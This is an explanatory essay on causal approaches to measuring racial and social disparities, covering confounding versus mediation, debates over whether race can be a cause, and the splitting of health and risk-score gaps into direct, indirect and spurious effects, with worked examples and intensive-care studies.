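Suppose 60% of the marginalised group and 20% of the privileged group have low socioeconomic status at birth. Everyone has at least a 20% risk of uncontrolled high blood pressure in middle age. Low status adds 20 percentage points to that risk, and membership of the marginalised group adds another 5 because of discrimination later in life. The average risk is

$$0.20 + 0.05 + 0.6 \times 0.20 = 0.37$$

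in the marginalised group and

$$0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.24$$

in the privileged group, a gap of 13 points.

In the first graph, which follows the hiring graph of Mitchell and colleagues, history produced both race and status ($R \leftarrow H \rightarrow S$). Changing a person's race would not change their family's status, so their risk would change by only 5 points. The other 8 points are the 40-point racial gap in the rate of low status multiplied by the 20 points that low status adds to risk. They are a spurious effect because they arise through a back-door path.

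In the second graph, race affects status ($R \rightarrow S$), and nothing else connects the two. Moving people from the privileged to the marginalised group would raise their chance of low status from 20% to 60%, which would add an average of 8 points to their risk, on top of the 5 from later discrimination. The effect of race is therefore 13 points, and the spurious effect is zero.

Suppose an insurer uses a risk score based on status alone. It assigns 40% to everyone with low status at birth and 20% to everyone else, so the average score is 32% in the marginalised group and 24% in the privileged group. On the first graph the score is counterfactually fair, because changing a person's race does not change their status.

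On the second graph the score is unfair, because group membership affects socioeconomic status. Of 100 marginalised people, 60 have low status. If all 100 had belonged to the privileged group, only 20 would have had low status. So at least 40 of the 60 would not have had low status, and their score would have been 20% instead of 40%.

On both graphs, the disparity in risk is the whole 13 points if status is non-allowable. If status is allowable, the researcher compares people of the same status and finds a disparity of 5 points on both graphs.

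| | History produced race and status | Race affects status |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of race on risk | 5 points | 13 points |
| Spurious effect | 8 points | 0 points |
| Score based on status alone | Counterfactually fair | Counterfactually unfair |
| Disparity, status non-allowable | 13 points | 13 points |
| Disparity, status allowable | 5 points | 5 points |

More data on race, status and blood pressure would not help choose between the graphs, because both can fit any pattern in those three variables. Each graph could also be partly right. If race accounted for 10 points of the 40-point difference in low status and history for the other 30, the effect of race would be 7 points and the spurious effect 6.

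### What the adjusted difference means

A regression that includes race and status at birth gives a coefficient of 5 points for race whichever graph is right, but the meaning of that coefficient depends on the graph. As Nuru-Jeter and colleagues explain, researchers who treat status as a confounder interpret the coefficient as the effect of race, while those who treat it as a mediator interpret it as the direct effect only. Here, the direct effect leaves out the 8 points that pass through status. The coefficient can also be too large if the data on status are poor. For example, if a survey records parents' income but not their wealth, the coefficient for race includes some of the influence of wealth.

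VanderWeele and Robinson's interpretation does not require a choice between the graphs, because it imagines equalising status at birth and leaves race alone. If only 20% of the marginalised group had low status, its risk would be

$$0.20 + 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.29,$$

which is 5 points above the privileged group's 24%. The race coefficient is this remaining gap, and equalising status would remove the other 8 points on either graph.

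The interpretation requires the link between status and risk to be causal. Suppose that half of the 20 points associated with low status are caused by pollution in the neighbourhoods where poor families live, and that raising a family's status would not reduce its exposure. The race coefficient would still be 5, but equalising status would remove only 4 points of the gap and leave 9.

*Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* describes this as the "weaker" of two interpretations that VanderWeele and Robinson offer. The "stronger" one divides race into components, such as a person's skin colour, their parents' skin colour, their genetic background and their cultural context, and defines the effect of race as the joint effect of changing them. This requires more assumptions, since one has to imagine changing each component and account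 for whatever else is associated with it. It also leaves open the choice between 5 and 13 points, because if the parents' skin colour had been different, employers might have paid them more, and the child might not have been born poor.

The effect of race also becomes harder to isolate as segregation increases, because the analysis needs families from both groups at each level of status. The same commentary describes work by Messer and colleagues on preterm birth, in which segregation had made some combinations of race and social status so rare that regression estimates rested on little or no data. Epidemiologists call this structural confounding. In the most extreme case, every marginalised family would have low status and no privileged family would. The risks in the example would then be 45% and 20%, and no analysis of those data could show how much of the 25-point gap came from status.

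### When the imagined change of race happens

Anyone who imagines changing a person's race has to decide when the change happens. To see how much this matters, suppose that 2 of the 5 points in the example come from how clinicians treat marginalised patients, and 3 from discrimination at school and work. Suppose also that half of the group difference in status at birth comes from employers' discrimination against the parents, and the other half from discrimination against the grandparents, which left them with less to pass on.

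| When race changes | What stays the same | Effect of race |
|---|---|---|
| At the clinic | The patient's life until then | 2 points |
| At birth | The family's status | 5 points |
| Before the parents start work | What the grandparents passed on | 9 points |
| Before the grandparents start work | Earlier family history | 13 points |

All four rows describe the same society and the same 13-point gap. The first graph matches a change in race at birth, and the second matches a change two generations earlier. People who disagree about the arrow between race and status are therefore partly disagreeing about whose race is meant, and when.

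Nuru-Jeter and colleagues quote Kaufman and Cooper, who argue that a person's race is fixed before anyone measures their social position, so all such measures are "downstream of the exposure" in a racially stratified society. This is convincing for a person's income at forty, but less so for their family's income when they were born. Discrimination against the parents may well have reduced that income, but the baby's own race can hardly have done so.

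The best time at which to imagine a change of race depends on the question. Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, considers a job candidate who was turned down last week and suspects discrimination. The relevant change happens when the employer reads the application, because a whole life as a person of another race might have led to a different career and no application to this employer. Someone studying why a racial group has worse health has more reason to place the change earlier.

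### Whether race can be a cause

Some statisticians think the question has no definite answer, whatever time one chooses. Donald Rubin and Paul Holland coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation". They define a causal effect as a comparison of what happens under two treatments that an experimenter could assign, at least in principle. Nobody can assign people a race, so on their view race is not a cause.

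Epidemiologists often describe this in terms of an assumption called consistency. To estimate the effect of an exposure, they need to define it precisely enough that any remaining variation in how people receive it doesn't affect the outcome. Race doesn't meet this requirement in the example above, because each of the four ways of changing it has a different effect.

Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, responds to a similar argument about body weight. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and S. L. Taubman had argued that the effect of obesity on mortality is not well defined, because people who reach the same weight by diet or by exercise may have different risks of death. Pearl replies that the effect of a variable is separate from the effects of the methods used to change it. For example, one can raise a tyre's pressure by adding gas or by heating it, and each method has side effects,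 but it still makes sense to ask how the pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride. Pearl imagines a minimal intervention that changes only the variable and lets everything that normally responds to it do so. In this framework, sex is a cause because hormone levels and height respond to it.

The philosophers Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour also defended the view that race is a cause in *Race and Sex Are Causes* (2014), a commentary published alongside VanderWeele and Robinson's paper. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) list them with Pearl among those who think something can be a cause even if people cannot manipulate it in practice.

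An effect can exist even if nobody could run the experiment, but this does not settle what happens to the family's status in the example. Race has no agreed definition comparable to the physical definition of tyre pressure, which does not depend on how one changes the pressure. Pearl's minimal intervention lets a variable's effects respond and leaves everything else alone. The two graphs differ on whether family status is one of those effects, so the intervention gives 5 points on one and 13 on the other.

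Another response is to study perceived race. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers similar résumés with randomly assigned, stereotypically Black or White names, and found that the name affected the chance of a callback. Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 that the cause in such studies is the employer's perception of the applicant's race, which an experimenter can change.

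Weinberger partly agrees, but points out that perceived race cannot simply replace race in a causal graph, because the current employer's perception does not explain an applicant's earlier disadvantages. In the blood pressure example, an experiment on clinicians' perceptions could detect at most the 2 points that arise at the clinic.

### Whether social position is part of race

A more radical objection is that both graphs misrepresent race by treating it as a trait that a person has independently of their social position. The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that social position is part of what makes someone a member of a race.

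In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) applies this to tests for discrimination. Weinberger recounts her example of an imaginary society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and Non-Royals step off the pavement to let them pass. An anthropologist who studied only how capes affect pedestrians would miss that Non-Royals step aside because the other person is a Royal, which is a matter of rank. Similarly, Kohler-Hausmann thinks that experiments which change one trait and hold everything else constant reduce race to something superficial, such as skin colour.

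Hu and Kohler-Hausmann challenge modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph represents a separate mechanism that could be changed without disturbing the others. In the Berkeley admissions example, this assumption lets an analyst imagine that everyone applies to the mathematics department, and then change only the sex on the application form. They object that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. If women's exclusion from certain subjects helps give the category its meaning, removing that exclusion changes the category. They propose diagrams that show what makes up a social group instead of what the group causes.

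In the blood pressure example, this could mean that a high rate of inherited poverty is part of what defines the marginalised group in that society. Poverty would then be neither a confounder nor a mediator, and it would be a mistake to ask whether race has an effect of 5 or 13 points.

This seems more plausible for groups than for individuals. In the example, 40% of the marginalised group are not born poor, so being born poor cannot be what makes someone a member. A researcher can therefore still compare poor and better-off members. But the group's poverty may shape how others treat even its better-off members, for instance if a bank assumes that they are poor. In that case, the 5 points that remain after adjusting for status might disappear if the groups were equally well off. This is also a problem for VanderWeele and Robinson's interpretation, which assumes that equalising status would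 leave the 5 points unchanged.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, raise a further problem about which counterfactual to use. One influential theory holds that a counterfactual is true if its consequence follows in the possible worlds most similar to ours. In their example, a Latina applicant named Nora is refused a loan. Whether she would have got it had she not been Latina depends on which worlds count as most similar, and different standards of similarity can give contradictory answers. One standard might keep Nora's income of $40,000, while another might keep her talents and effort and let her income differ. Kasirzadeh and Smart do not reject all counterfactuals, but they conclude that social categories may usually not allow this kind of manipulation. They want researchers who manipulate social categories in this way to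 state the choices and value judgements involved.

Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) uses the case of Jamal, a Black student with a 3.7 grade average at a mostly Black school, to show how hard those choices can be. If he were White, he might have the same grades at the same school. He might instead have a 3.9 there, after an adjustment for the racial gap within the school, or a 3.82 at the mostly White school nearby, after an adjustment for the national gap. All of these adjustments could be based on accurate data, but the data do not show which one is fair to Jamal.

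### Experiments that change only a signal

Weinberger accepts much of what Kohler-Hausmann says about race but thinks counterfactual tests can still detect discrimination. These tests change a signal of race, such as a name, and are informative because employers treat the name as a sign of the applicant's race. The experimenter gives the applicant the name they would plausibly have had if they belonged to the other group. An ordinary intervention would instead cut the link between the name and race, making the name useless as a signal.

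A signal can indicate a social category without being the category itself. Weinberger compares race with the authenticity of a painting. An authentic painting is worth more than a near-identical forgery only because people value authenticity. Nobody can make a forgery authentic to test the effect on its price, but a seller can describe the same painting as authentic or forged and compare the offers. Likewise, giving a Non-Royal the cape and stick that signal Royal rank would show whether people treat the two ranks differently, even though it would not make that person a Royal.

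Researchers can also block a signal instead of changing it. In 2006, Grogger and Ridgeway compared police traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark. A larger racial disparity in daylight stops would be evidence that officers take race into account.

These tests work less well when the signals are hard to separate from everything else about a person. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, researchers staged a play in which a man performed Hillary Clinton's part and a woman performed Donald Trump's, with the same words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than the original, partly because he smiled so much. But people interpret a smile differently depending on who is smiling, so this does not show that Clinton benefited from being a woman. A fair test might also have to change the smile and an open-ended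 list of other behaviour. Weinberger doubts that the question has a meaningful answer in such a case.

Inherited poverty raises a similar problem. Weinberger admits that changing a signal cannot separate the influence of race from that of class, because whoever designs the test has already decided where one ends and the other begins. For example, an experimenter can put a poor neighbourhood's address only on the résumés with Black names, which treats the address as part of the signal of race, or use the same address on every résumé, which treats it as separate from race. So Weinberger defends experiments on employers and clinicians well, but doesn't offer a way to classify the 8 points in the blood pressure example.

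### Counterfactuals that leave race unchanged

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, use backtracking counterfactuals to avoid changing race. They keep every causal mechanism as it is and ask what different starting conditions could have led to a different outcome. For a rejected applicant, they ask what would explain an offer to this person, given their actual race.

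Bynum and colleagues say that two groups have equal opportunity if the relevant characteristics have the same distribution in both groups across the scenarios that lead to a given outcome. Their main example is an employer who makes an offer to anyone who belongs to the majority group or has the right qualifications. Suppose half of each group is qualified. Minority applicants are then qualified in every scenario that leads to an offer, but majority applicants, who always get offers, are qualified in only half. The employer therefore fails the test, and the analyst can show this without imagining anyone as a member of another race.

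The method answers the objection about manipulation because it involves no intervention and so does not assume modularity. It helps less with inherited poverty. The lender in the earlier example refuses everyone born into a poor family. If an analyst treats family status as the relevant characteristic, applicants in both groups get loans only in scenarios where they were not born poor. The lender therefore provides equal opportunity under this definition, even though it approves 40% of one group and 80% of the other.

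Bynum and colleagues also measure effort, meaning how far a person's characteristics would have to change for the outcome to change. This could show that more of the marginalised group initially fail the lender's rule. But their measures concern characteristics that people can change, which do not include the family they were born into. The analyst still needs a causal model of how race, status and qualifications are related.

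### Whether the causal line can settle what is unfair

In the blood pressure example, the insurer's score is fair on one graph and unfair on the other, although each child's family, score and risk are the same on both. The arrow from race to status can make a moral difference only if it represents something that matters morally.

Racial wrongdoing can make children poor on either graph, so it doesn't distinguish the two. On the second graph, somebody treated people differently because of race, and children are poor as a result. On the first graph, the history that made children poor can include officials segregating housing and banks refusing loans to Black families, which left those families' descendants poor. That was also discrimination because of race, though not because of the race of a child who had yet to be born. As with the mother's race earlier, whether the path is directed or back-door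 depends on whose race the graph starts from.

A defender of the causal criteria could reply that the two graphs don't make the verdict arbitrary. If race means the child's own race at birth, the order of events largely settles which graph to use. The family was already poor, so the first graph is correct, and the insurer does not disadvantage the child because of the child's race. This reply removes the contradiction between the graphs, but someone had to choose the child's race over the grandparents', and no causal fact determines that choice. It makes sense for a court deciding whether the insurer discriminated, but less sense for a government asking whether segregation still harms children.

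Besides, directed and back-door paths both include differences that most people would accept and differences that many would not. Many people would accept the directed path from gender through the fitness test for construction workers, for example. For a back-door path, suppose a marginalised group is younger than the rest of the population because many of its families immigrated recently. Migration history then affects both group membership and age, and the group's lower average blood pressure is partly a spurious effect. Researchers would normally adjust for age without thinking that anyone had suffered an injustice. Poverty inherited from segregation also reaches the outcome by a back-door path, but many people would not accept the resulting difference.

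The distinction still matters in discrimination law. Weinberger points out that an employer may legally reject a candidate out of dislike, so a law against racial discrimination needs some way to tell whether race caused the rejection. An inquiry that held the employer responsible for every disadvantage a candidate inherited could not establish this.

*Disparate Causes* goes too far in the other direction. It argues that moral judgements about outcomes shape causal diagrams, and not the reverse, and that whether the actual racial gap in health is unjust does not depend on what Black people's health would have been in a counterfactual scenario. This fits the public health definitions that do not require proof of a cause, and it is a fair criticism of anyone who tries to derive a moral verdict from a graph. Phenomenal World (2020) later made a related criticism of research on police violence,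 that isolating a direct effect of race means setting aside the surrounding racial inequality in housing, education and health.

Moral judgements about a gap often depend on its causes. Many people would change their minds about a 13-point gap if they learned that it came entirely from age. To learn this, they would need to know the effects of age and poverty, but not whether race is itself a cause. Causes also matter for deciding what to do. Equalising status at birth would remove 8 points of the gap if low status itself causes the extra risk, but only 4 if half of that risk comes from pollution. A government choosing between raising poor families' incomes and cleaning the air in their neighbourhoods needs to know which is true.

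## Splitting an observed gap into direct, indirect and back-door parts

Most causal fairness criteria ignore back-door paths, so a gap that comes from inherited poverty does not count against a decision. One branch of the field measures that part of the gap. In *Fairness in Decision-Making*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) split the difference between two groups into direct, indirect and spurious (back-door) effects, and treat all three as possible discrimination.

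One example is redlining, in which a bank refuses loans in certain areas and so turns away more applicants of one race. Another is a lawsuit over religious discrimination in an invented society where education makes people less religious. A company there hires only applicants with higher education, and ends up hiring every non-believer and no believers. An expert witness tries six existing measures of discrimination and finds no discrimination, because an applicant's religion doesn't affect anything the company looks at. The gap comes entirely from the back-door path through education. Education is a legitimate ground for hiring in this example, so the company might win its case. But the court first needs to know how much of the gap that path accounts for, and none of the six measures provides that figure.

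### Three steps between the groups

The method moves from the privileged group's average outcome to the marginalised group's in three steps, each changing one thing. Let $C$ be the confounders, such as socioeconomic status at birth, and $Y(0)$ the outcome a person would have as a member of the privileged group. $Y(0, M(1))$ is the outcome they would have in the privileged group if their mediators, such as education, were what they would have been in the marginalised group.

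The spurious effect compares the groups as if everyone belonged to the privileged one, so that only their confounders differ:

$$E[Y(0) \mid R=1] - E[Y(0) \mid R=0].$$

The indirect effect is the change in the marginalised group's average when its members get the mediators that come with belonging to that group:

$$E[Y(0, M(1)) \mid R=1] - E[Y(0) \mid R=1].$$

The direct effect is what remains, which is the change when other people also respond to them as members of the marginalised group:

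$$E[Y(1) \mid R=1] - E[Y(0, M(1)) \mid R=1].$$

When one adds the three, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the observed gap, $E[Y \mid R=1] - E[Y \mid R=0]$.

In the earlier blood pressure example, the average risk was 24% in the privileged group and 37% in the marginalised group. If history produced both race and status, the spurious effect is the 8 points that come from low status at birth. Discrimination at school and work adds an indirect effect of 3 points, and clinicians' treatment adds a direct effect of 2. If race affects status instead, the 8 points are part of the indirect effect.

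Zhang and Bareinboim show how to calculate each effect from ordinary data. In the same order, the formulas are

$$\sum_{c,m} E[Y \mid R=0, m, c]\,P(m \mid R=0, c)\,\big[P(c \mid R=1) - P(c \mid R=0)\big],$$

$$\sum_{c,m} E[Y \mid R=0, m, c]\,\big[P(m \mid R=1, c) - P(m \mid R=0, c)\big]\,P(c \mid R=1),$$

$$\sum_{c,m} \big[E[Y \mid R=1, m, c] - E[Y \mid R=0, m, c]\big]\,P(m \mid R=1, c)\,P(c \mid R=1).$$

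The square brackets show what differs between the groups in each formula. In the first, the groups differ in how common each background is. In the second, they differ in the mediators of people with the same background, and in the third, they differ in the outcomes of people with the same background and mediators.

The sizes of the parts can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose that discrimination harms only people of low status and adds 10 points to their risk. The marginalised group's risk is then 38%, and the gap is 14 points. Starting with the confounders, as above, gives a spurious effect of 8 points and a direct effect of 6. Zhang and Bareinboim also give a version that starts with the direct effect, measured among members of the privileged group. Only 20% of them have low status, so the direct effect is 2 points and the spurious effect is 12. The 4 points that move from the direct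 to the spurious effect exist only because poverty and discrimination occur together, and neither version is more correct. In a linear model without such interactions, the order makes no difference.

Splitting a gap can change which policy looks best. In a simulation with a gap of 35.2 points, Zhang and Bareinboim found that removing the direct effect would leave 27.7 points, removing the indirect effect would leave 30.6, and blocking the back-door path would leave 12.1. They also use the split to interpret the American legal requirement that affirmative action be "narrowly tailored". If an institution can change only the direct effect, they would let it favour the disadvantaged group by up to the sum of the indirect and back-door effects, which is 27.7 points in the simulation.

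### The standard fairness model

Before using these formulas, an analyst has to decide which variables are confounders and which are mediators. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, offer a template called the standard fairness model. The analyst sorts the variables into four sets (the protected attribute, the confounders, the mediators and the outcome) and doesn't need to know how variables within a set affect one another.

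They apply the template to COMPAS, a tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, have used to predict reoffending. Non-White people were 9 percentage points more likely than White people to be classified as high-risk. In this model, age and sex are confounders, and juvenile offences, earlier adult offences and the seriousness of the charge are mediators.

The model allows the protected attribute and the confounders to share unmeasured causes. An analyst can therefore include the effects of segregation without measuring it, provided that the confounders cover all the conditions through which it affects the outcome. The analyst must also make the demanding assumption that there are no other hidden common causes of group membership, the mediators and the outcome. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) identifies hidden causes that could distort each of the three effects and derives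 bounds on the results when these causes are present.

The formulas also require that group membership does not affect the confounders. *Causal Fairness Analysis* gives zip code as an example of a confounder. That is reasonable for the zip code where someone was born, but doubtful for an adult's current zip code, because discrimination by employers and landlords can affect where people live.

### Justified grounds

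Plečko and Bareinboim relate their framework to two doctrines in American and European law. Disparate treatment means using the protected attribute itself in a decision. Disparate impact means harming a protected group through a practice that looks neutral. A defendant in a disparate impact case can appeal to business necessity, for example by showing that the job requires the diploma that one group more often lacks.

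The framework lets users mark variables or whole pathways as business necessities. According to *Mind the Gap* (2024), any direct, indirect or spurious pathway without this justification counts as discriminatory, so a back-door path is unacceptable unless someone argues for an exception. *Fair Enough?* (2023) explains that users can also justify one confounder and not another.

Marking a variable as a business necessity has much the same effect as treating it as allowable, but the reasons can differ. Business necessity depends on how useful the variable is to the decision-maker. According to *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024), some rulings of the European Court of Justice have accepted a large enough loss of accuracy as support for a claim of business necessity. An insurer could therefore argue that it needs data on childhood poverty because its predictions are worse without them. Jackson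 would probably still treat childhood poverty as non-allowable, since a variable can predict bad health without being a fair reason for it.

### Dividing the spurious effect among confounders

A spurious effect can combine the influence of age with that of inherited poverty. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) presents a method for separating the contributions of individual confounders.

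Knowing which group someone belongs to usually gives information about their age and income. The method blocks this inference for one confounder at a time. In the first step, it gives each group the whole population's distribution of the first confounder, $C_1$, and lets the others vary with it as they actually do within the group:

$$\sum_{c_1} E[Y \mid R=r, C_1=c_1]\,P(c_1).$$

The change in the group's average is the contribution of $C_1$. The next step also equalises the second confounder, and so on. Causes have to come before their effects in this sequence, because otherwise the data do not determine the contributions.

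Suppose 4% of young patients who are not poor die in hospital. Old age adds 8 percentage points to the risk and poverty adds 3, whatever the patient's group. In the privileged group, 75% of patients are old and 20% are poor. In the marginalised group, which is the same size, 25% are old and 60% are poor, and poverty is equally common at each age.

| | Privileged group | Marginalised group | Difference |
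|---|---|---|---|
| Actual death rate | 10.6% | 7.8% | +2.8 |
| Same age distribution | 8.6% | 9.8% | −1.2 |
| Same age and poverty distributions | 9.2% | 9.2% | 0 |

The spurious effect favours the marginalised group by 2.8 points, because age contributes 4.0 points in its favour and poverty contributes 1.2 points against it. Someone who treats age as allowable and poverty as non-allowable would stop at the second row and report a disparity of 1.2 points. The formula for the first step is the one Jackson uses to standardise for an allowable covariate, with the combined population as the standard.

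Plečko and Bareinboim tested the method on the COMPAS data. White people were classified as high-risk 2.6 percentage points less often than the whole population would be if everyone were White. Age accounted for 2.2 of those points and sex for 0.4.

### Deaths in intensive care

The largest application to health is *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025), a study of intensive care. It compared deaths in hospital between Indigenous and non-Indigenous patients in Australia, and between African-American and White patients at a hospital in Boston.

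The Australian data cover 1,035,890 admissions to 181 hospitals between 2018 and 2024, and 3.7% of the patients were Indigenous. The Boston data cover 38,844 admissions between 2008 and 2019, and 11.9% of the patients were African-American. The confounders were age and sex, and in Australia also socioeconomic status, which the researchers measured by matching each patient's postcode to an official index of advantage. The mediators were the diagnosis, whether the admission was planned, and measures of how ill the patient was, which for Boston included a score for chronic illness.

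The study subtracts the minority's death rate from the majority's, so a positive number favours minority patients. The effects are in percentage points.

| | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Majority death rate | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| Minority death rate | 7.9% | 6.9% |
| Gap | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Spurious effect | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Indirect effect | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Direct effect | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The overall gaps have opposite signs in the two countries, but each of the three effects has the same sign in both. In Australia, 7.9% of Indigenous patients died. The estimates imply that 8.4% would have died without the direct effect, and 5.7% if their mediators had also taken the values they would have had as non-Indigenous patients. The majority's death rate was 7.5%, and the remaining 1.8-point gap reflects differences in age, sex and status.

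The indirect effect harmed minority patients in both places. They were more likely to arrive as emergencies and to be admitted for a medical condition rather than surgery (69% versus 45% in Australia, and 75% versus 60% in Boston). Both kinds of admission carry a higher risk of death. Minority patients also had worse chronic health or greater frailty. After adjusting for age, Indigenous patients were more severely ill on arrival, but there was no clear difference in severity in Boston.

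Some of the Boston figure may not be an effect of race. Suppose poverty inherited from segregation gives many African-American patients worse chronic health. Without data on socioeconomic status, the analysis cannot assign this harm to a back-door path, so it includes it in the indirect effect. The same inherited disadvantage can therefore be part of the spurious effect in one country and the indirect effect in the other, only because one database records postcodes and the other doesn't.

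### How age hides the harm from low status

The spurious effect favours minority patients because they are younger, by 13.6 years on average in Australia and 6.3 in Boston. But Indigenous patients also have lower socioeconomic status, which raises their risk of death. The 1.8 points are the benefit of being younger minus this harm.

Plečko and colleagues do not divide the 1.8 points between age, sex and status, but the direction of each influence allows a rough calculation. If low status works against Indigenous patients and the contributions add up, age and sex together must favour them by more than 1.8 points. An analyst who treated age and sex as allowable and status as non-allowable would remove that advantage but keep the harm from low status, so the disparity would be more than 2.2 points instead of 0.4.

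This is a better summary of how Indigenous patients fare than either the crude gap or the spurious effect. A reader who saw only the spurious effect might conclude that back-door paths benefit Indigenous people, even though the path through poverty harms them.

The age difference may itself partly reflect injustice, though, since people can enter intensive care at fifty instead of sixty-six because they became seriously ill earlier. Plečko and colleagues think chronic illness and poor access to primary care most likely explain why minority patients are younger. Adjusting for age is still the right way to compare patients once they arrive, but it hides the injustice of needing intensive care so young, which would appear only in a comparison of whole populations.

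Treating status as a confounder is also questionable, because the index describes an adult patient's current postcode, not the family they were born into. If discrimination affected where Indigenous patients could live or what they earned, status is partly a mediator, and some of its harm belongs in the indirect effect. The spurious effect would then look even more favourable to Indigenous patients, and the indirect effect even worse.

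### The apparently protective direct effect

The direct effect is harder to explain. Among patients with the same age, diagnosis and recorded severity, minority patients were more likely to survive. This was true mainly of patients with medical conditions, not those who came for surgery.

Plečko and colleagues doubt that biology explains the gap, since Indigenous Australians and African Americans have very different ancestry and a biological advantage would probably help surgical patients too. Missing data on poverty would not explain it either, because poverty raises the risk of death. They propose instead that minority patients reach intensive care with conditions that a family doctor would have treated earlier in other people. These patients would be less ill than they appear in their records, so more of them would survive.

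An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that 20% of severe cases and 4% of milder cases die, and that hospital records do not fully distinguish the two. In a privileged population, 50 severe and 50 milder cases reach intensive care. In a marginalised population of the same size, 50 severe and 150 milder cases do, because fewer people can see a doctor in time. The death rate among patients is then lower in the marginalised population (8% compared with 12%), even though more of its people die (16 compared with 12).

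To test their explanation, the researchers compared the Australian admissions with census data, which they could do because the database covers 98% of the country's intensive care units. After adjusting for age, Indigenous people were 182% more likely than other Australians to enter intensive care for a medical reason, 79% more likely to enter for emergency surgery, and 14% less likely to enter for planned surgery. Across twelve combinations of age and admission type, the direct effect tended to be more protective where the excess in admissions was larger (correlation 0.45, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.68). Minority patients who survived were also more likely to return to intensive care, especially in the groups where they had seemed to do better.

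This supports the explanation reasonably well but doesn't prove it. The correlation is moderate and comes from only twelve groups. The researchers also had no data on how common each disease is among Indigenous people. If severe disease is more common among them, they would have more admissions even if their average patient were no less ill.

This explanation affects how to read the whole decomposition, because the formulas compare people who have already become patients, and group membership affects who becomes one. A favourable direct effect can therefore result from poor care before the hospital. Plečko and colleagues also conclude that the sign of an effect is not enough to establish whether a group suffers discrimination. They then built the Indigenous Intensive Care Equity Radar, a map that uses excess admissions in each area as a possible warning of poor primary care. In parts of the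 outback, Indigenous people were up to ten times as likely as others to enter intensive care.

### Survival over six months

In-hospital death rates leave out deaths after discharge. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, extended the decomposition to survival over time, using 249,958 Australian admissions from January 2023 to July 2024. Of these patients, 10,436 were Indigenous. National death records showed whether patients died after discharge.

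The method calculates the share of each group still alive on a given day and splits the difference into the same three effects. It has to allow for censoring, where the study stops following some patients before they die. Plečko assumes that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the time of censoring is unrelated to the time of death. This is plausible here because the data end on a fixed date.

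Non-Indigenous patients had a survival advantage that grew over the first three weeks and then shrank. By day 180 the estimate slightly favoured Indigenous patients, although from day 80 the data were compatible with no difference. A researcher who looked only at the overall gap could miss the indirect effect, which reduced Indigenous patients' survival by almost 3 points after 50 days and kept growing. That reduction is large given that fewer than 10% of all patients died. The direct effect favoured Indigenous patients and levelled off after about 50 days. The spurious effect also favoured them and grew until day 180, probably because of their age.

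Plečko also studied readmission to intensive care. Patients who die cannot be readmitted, and those most likely to die may also be the most likely to need readmission, so Plečko ran the analysis under three assumptions about how closely the two risks are related. Indigenous patients had a higher burden of readmission overall and along the indirect path. The direct effect also suggested more readmissions, which fits the idea that their better survival does not reflect better health, but the estimate was too uncertain for a firm conclusion.

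Plečko treats socioeconomic status as a confounder because it and Indigenous status may share historical causes without either causing the other. This reasoning has the same weakness as before, since the data again use current postcodes. Plečko acknowledges that remoteness could distort several of the effects, because it is related to who lives in an area, how ill they are on arrival and how they fare afterwards. The paper also counts any nonzero effect as evidence of a disparity. By that standard, younger patients' better survival is also a disparity, though a public health researcher would normally adjust for age first.

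### Predictions from health records

The same decomposition can show whether a prediction model enlarges the differences in its training data. In *A Pipeline for Enabling Path-Specific Causal Fairness in Observational Health Data*, Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026) tested this on American medical and insurance records. They compared men with women when predicting heart attacks and lupus, and Black with White patients when predicting type 2 diabetes and schizophrenia.

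The researchers define the prediction task, estimate the three effects in the data, and train an ordinary model. They then choose which effects to reduce and compare ways of reducing them. The table gives the size of each effect in percentage points, regardless of which group it favours, first in the data and then in the ordinary model's predictions.

| Condition | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
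| Heart attack | 0.3 → 7.3 | 0.8 → 15.3 | 0.1 → 0.5 |
| Lupus | 0.2 → 3.8 | 0.0 → 1.2 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 1.4 → 3.3 | 0.5 → 5.9 | 0.2 → 0.3 |
| Schizophrenia | 1.8 → 12.0 | 1.7 → 1.5 | 1.6 → 6.9 |

The direct effect grew in all four tasks, by a factor of 2.4 to 24. The largest factor, for heart attacks, means little by itself because the direct effect in the data was too small to distinguish from zero. Some of the growth may also come from the cut-off the researchers used to turn risk scores into yes-or-no predictions. They chose the one that best balanced missed cases against false alarms. If few patients develop the disease, such a cut-off can flag many more people than will get it, which allows a larger gap.

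No remedy worked best in every case. Kashyap and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a patient who develops the disease above one who does not. For heart attacks, a method that resamples the data to block unfair paths removed the direct effect and barely changed accuracy (0.809 against 0.812), but left an indirect effect of about 11 points. Using only the variables that differed least between men and women cut the indirect effect to 2.7 points but lowered accuracy to 0.695. For lupus, leaving race and gender out of the model increased the direct effect from 3.8 to 8.9 points.

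Kashyap and colleagues choose which effects to reduce based on known problems with each disease. For schizophrenia, they prioritize the direct effect because clinicians overdiagnose the condition in Black patients. They compare this choice with business necessity, but they do not declare the remaining effects acceptable. They say only that a model may not be able to remove every effect and still predict well.

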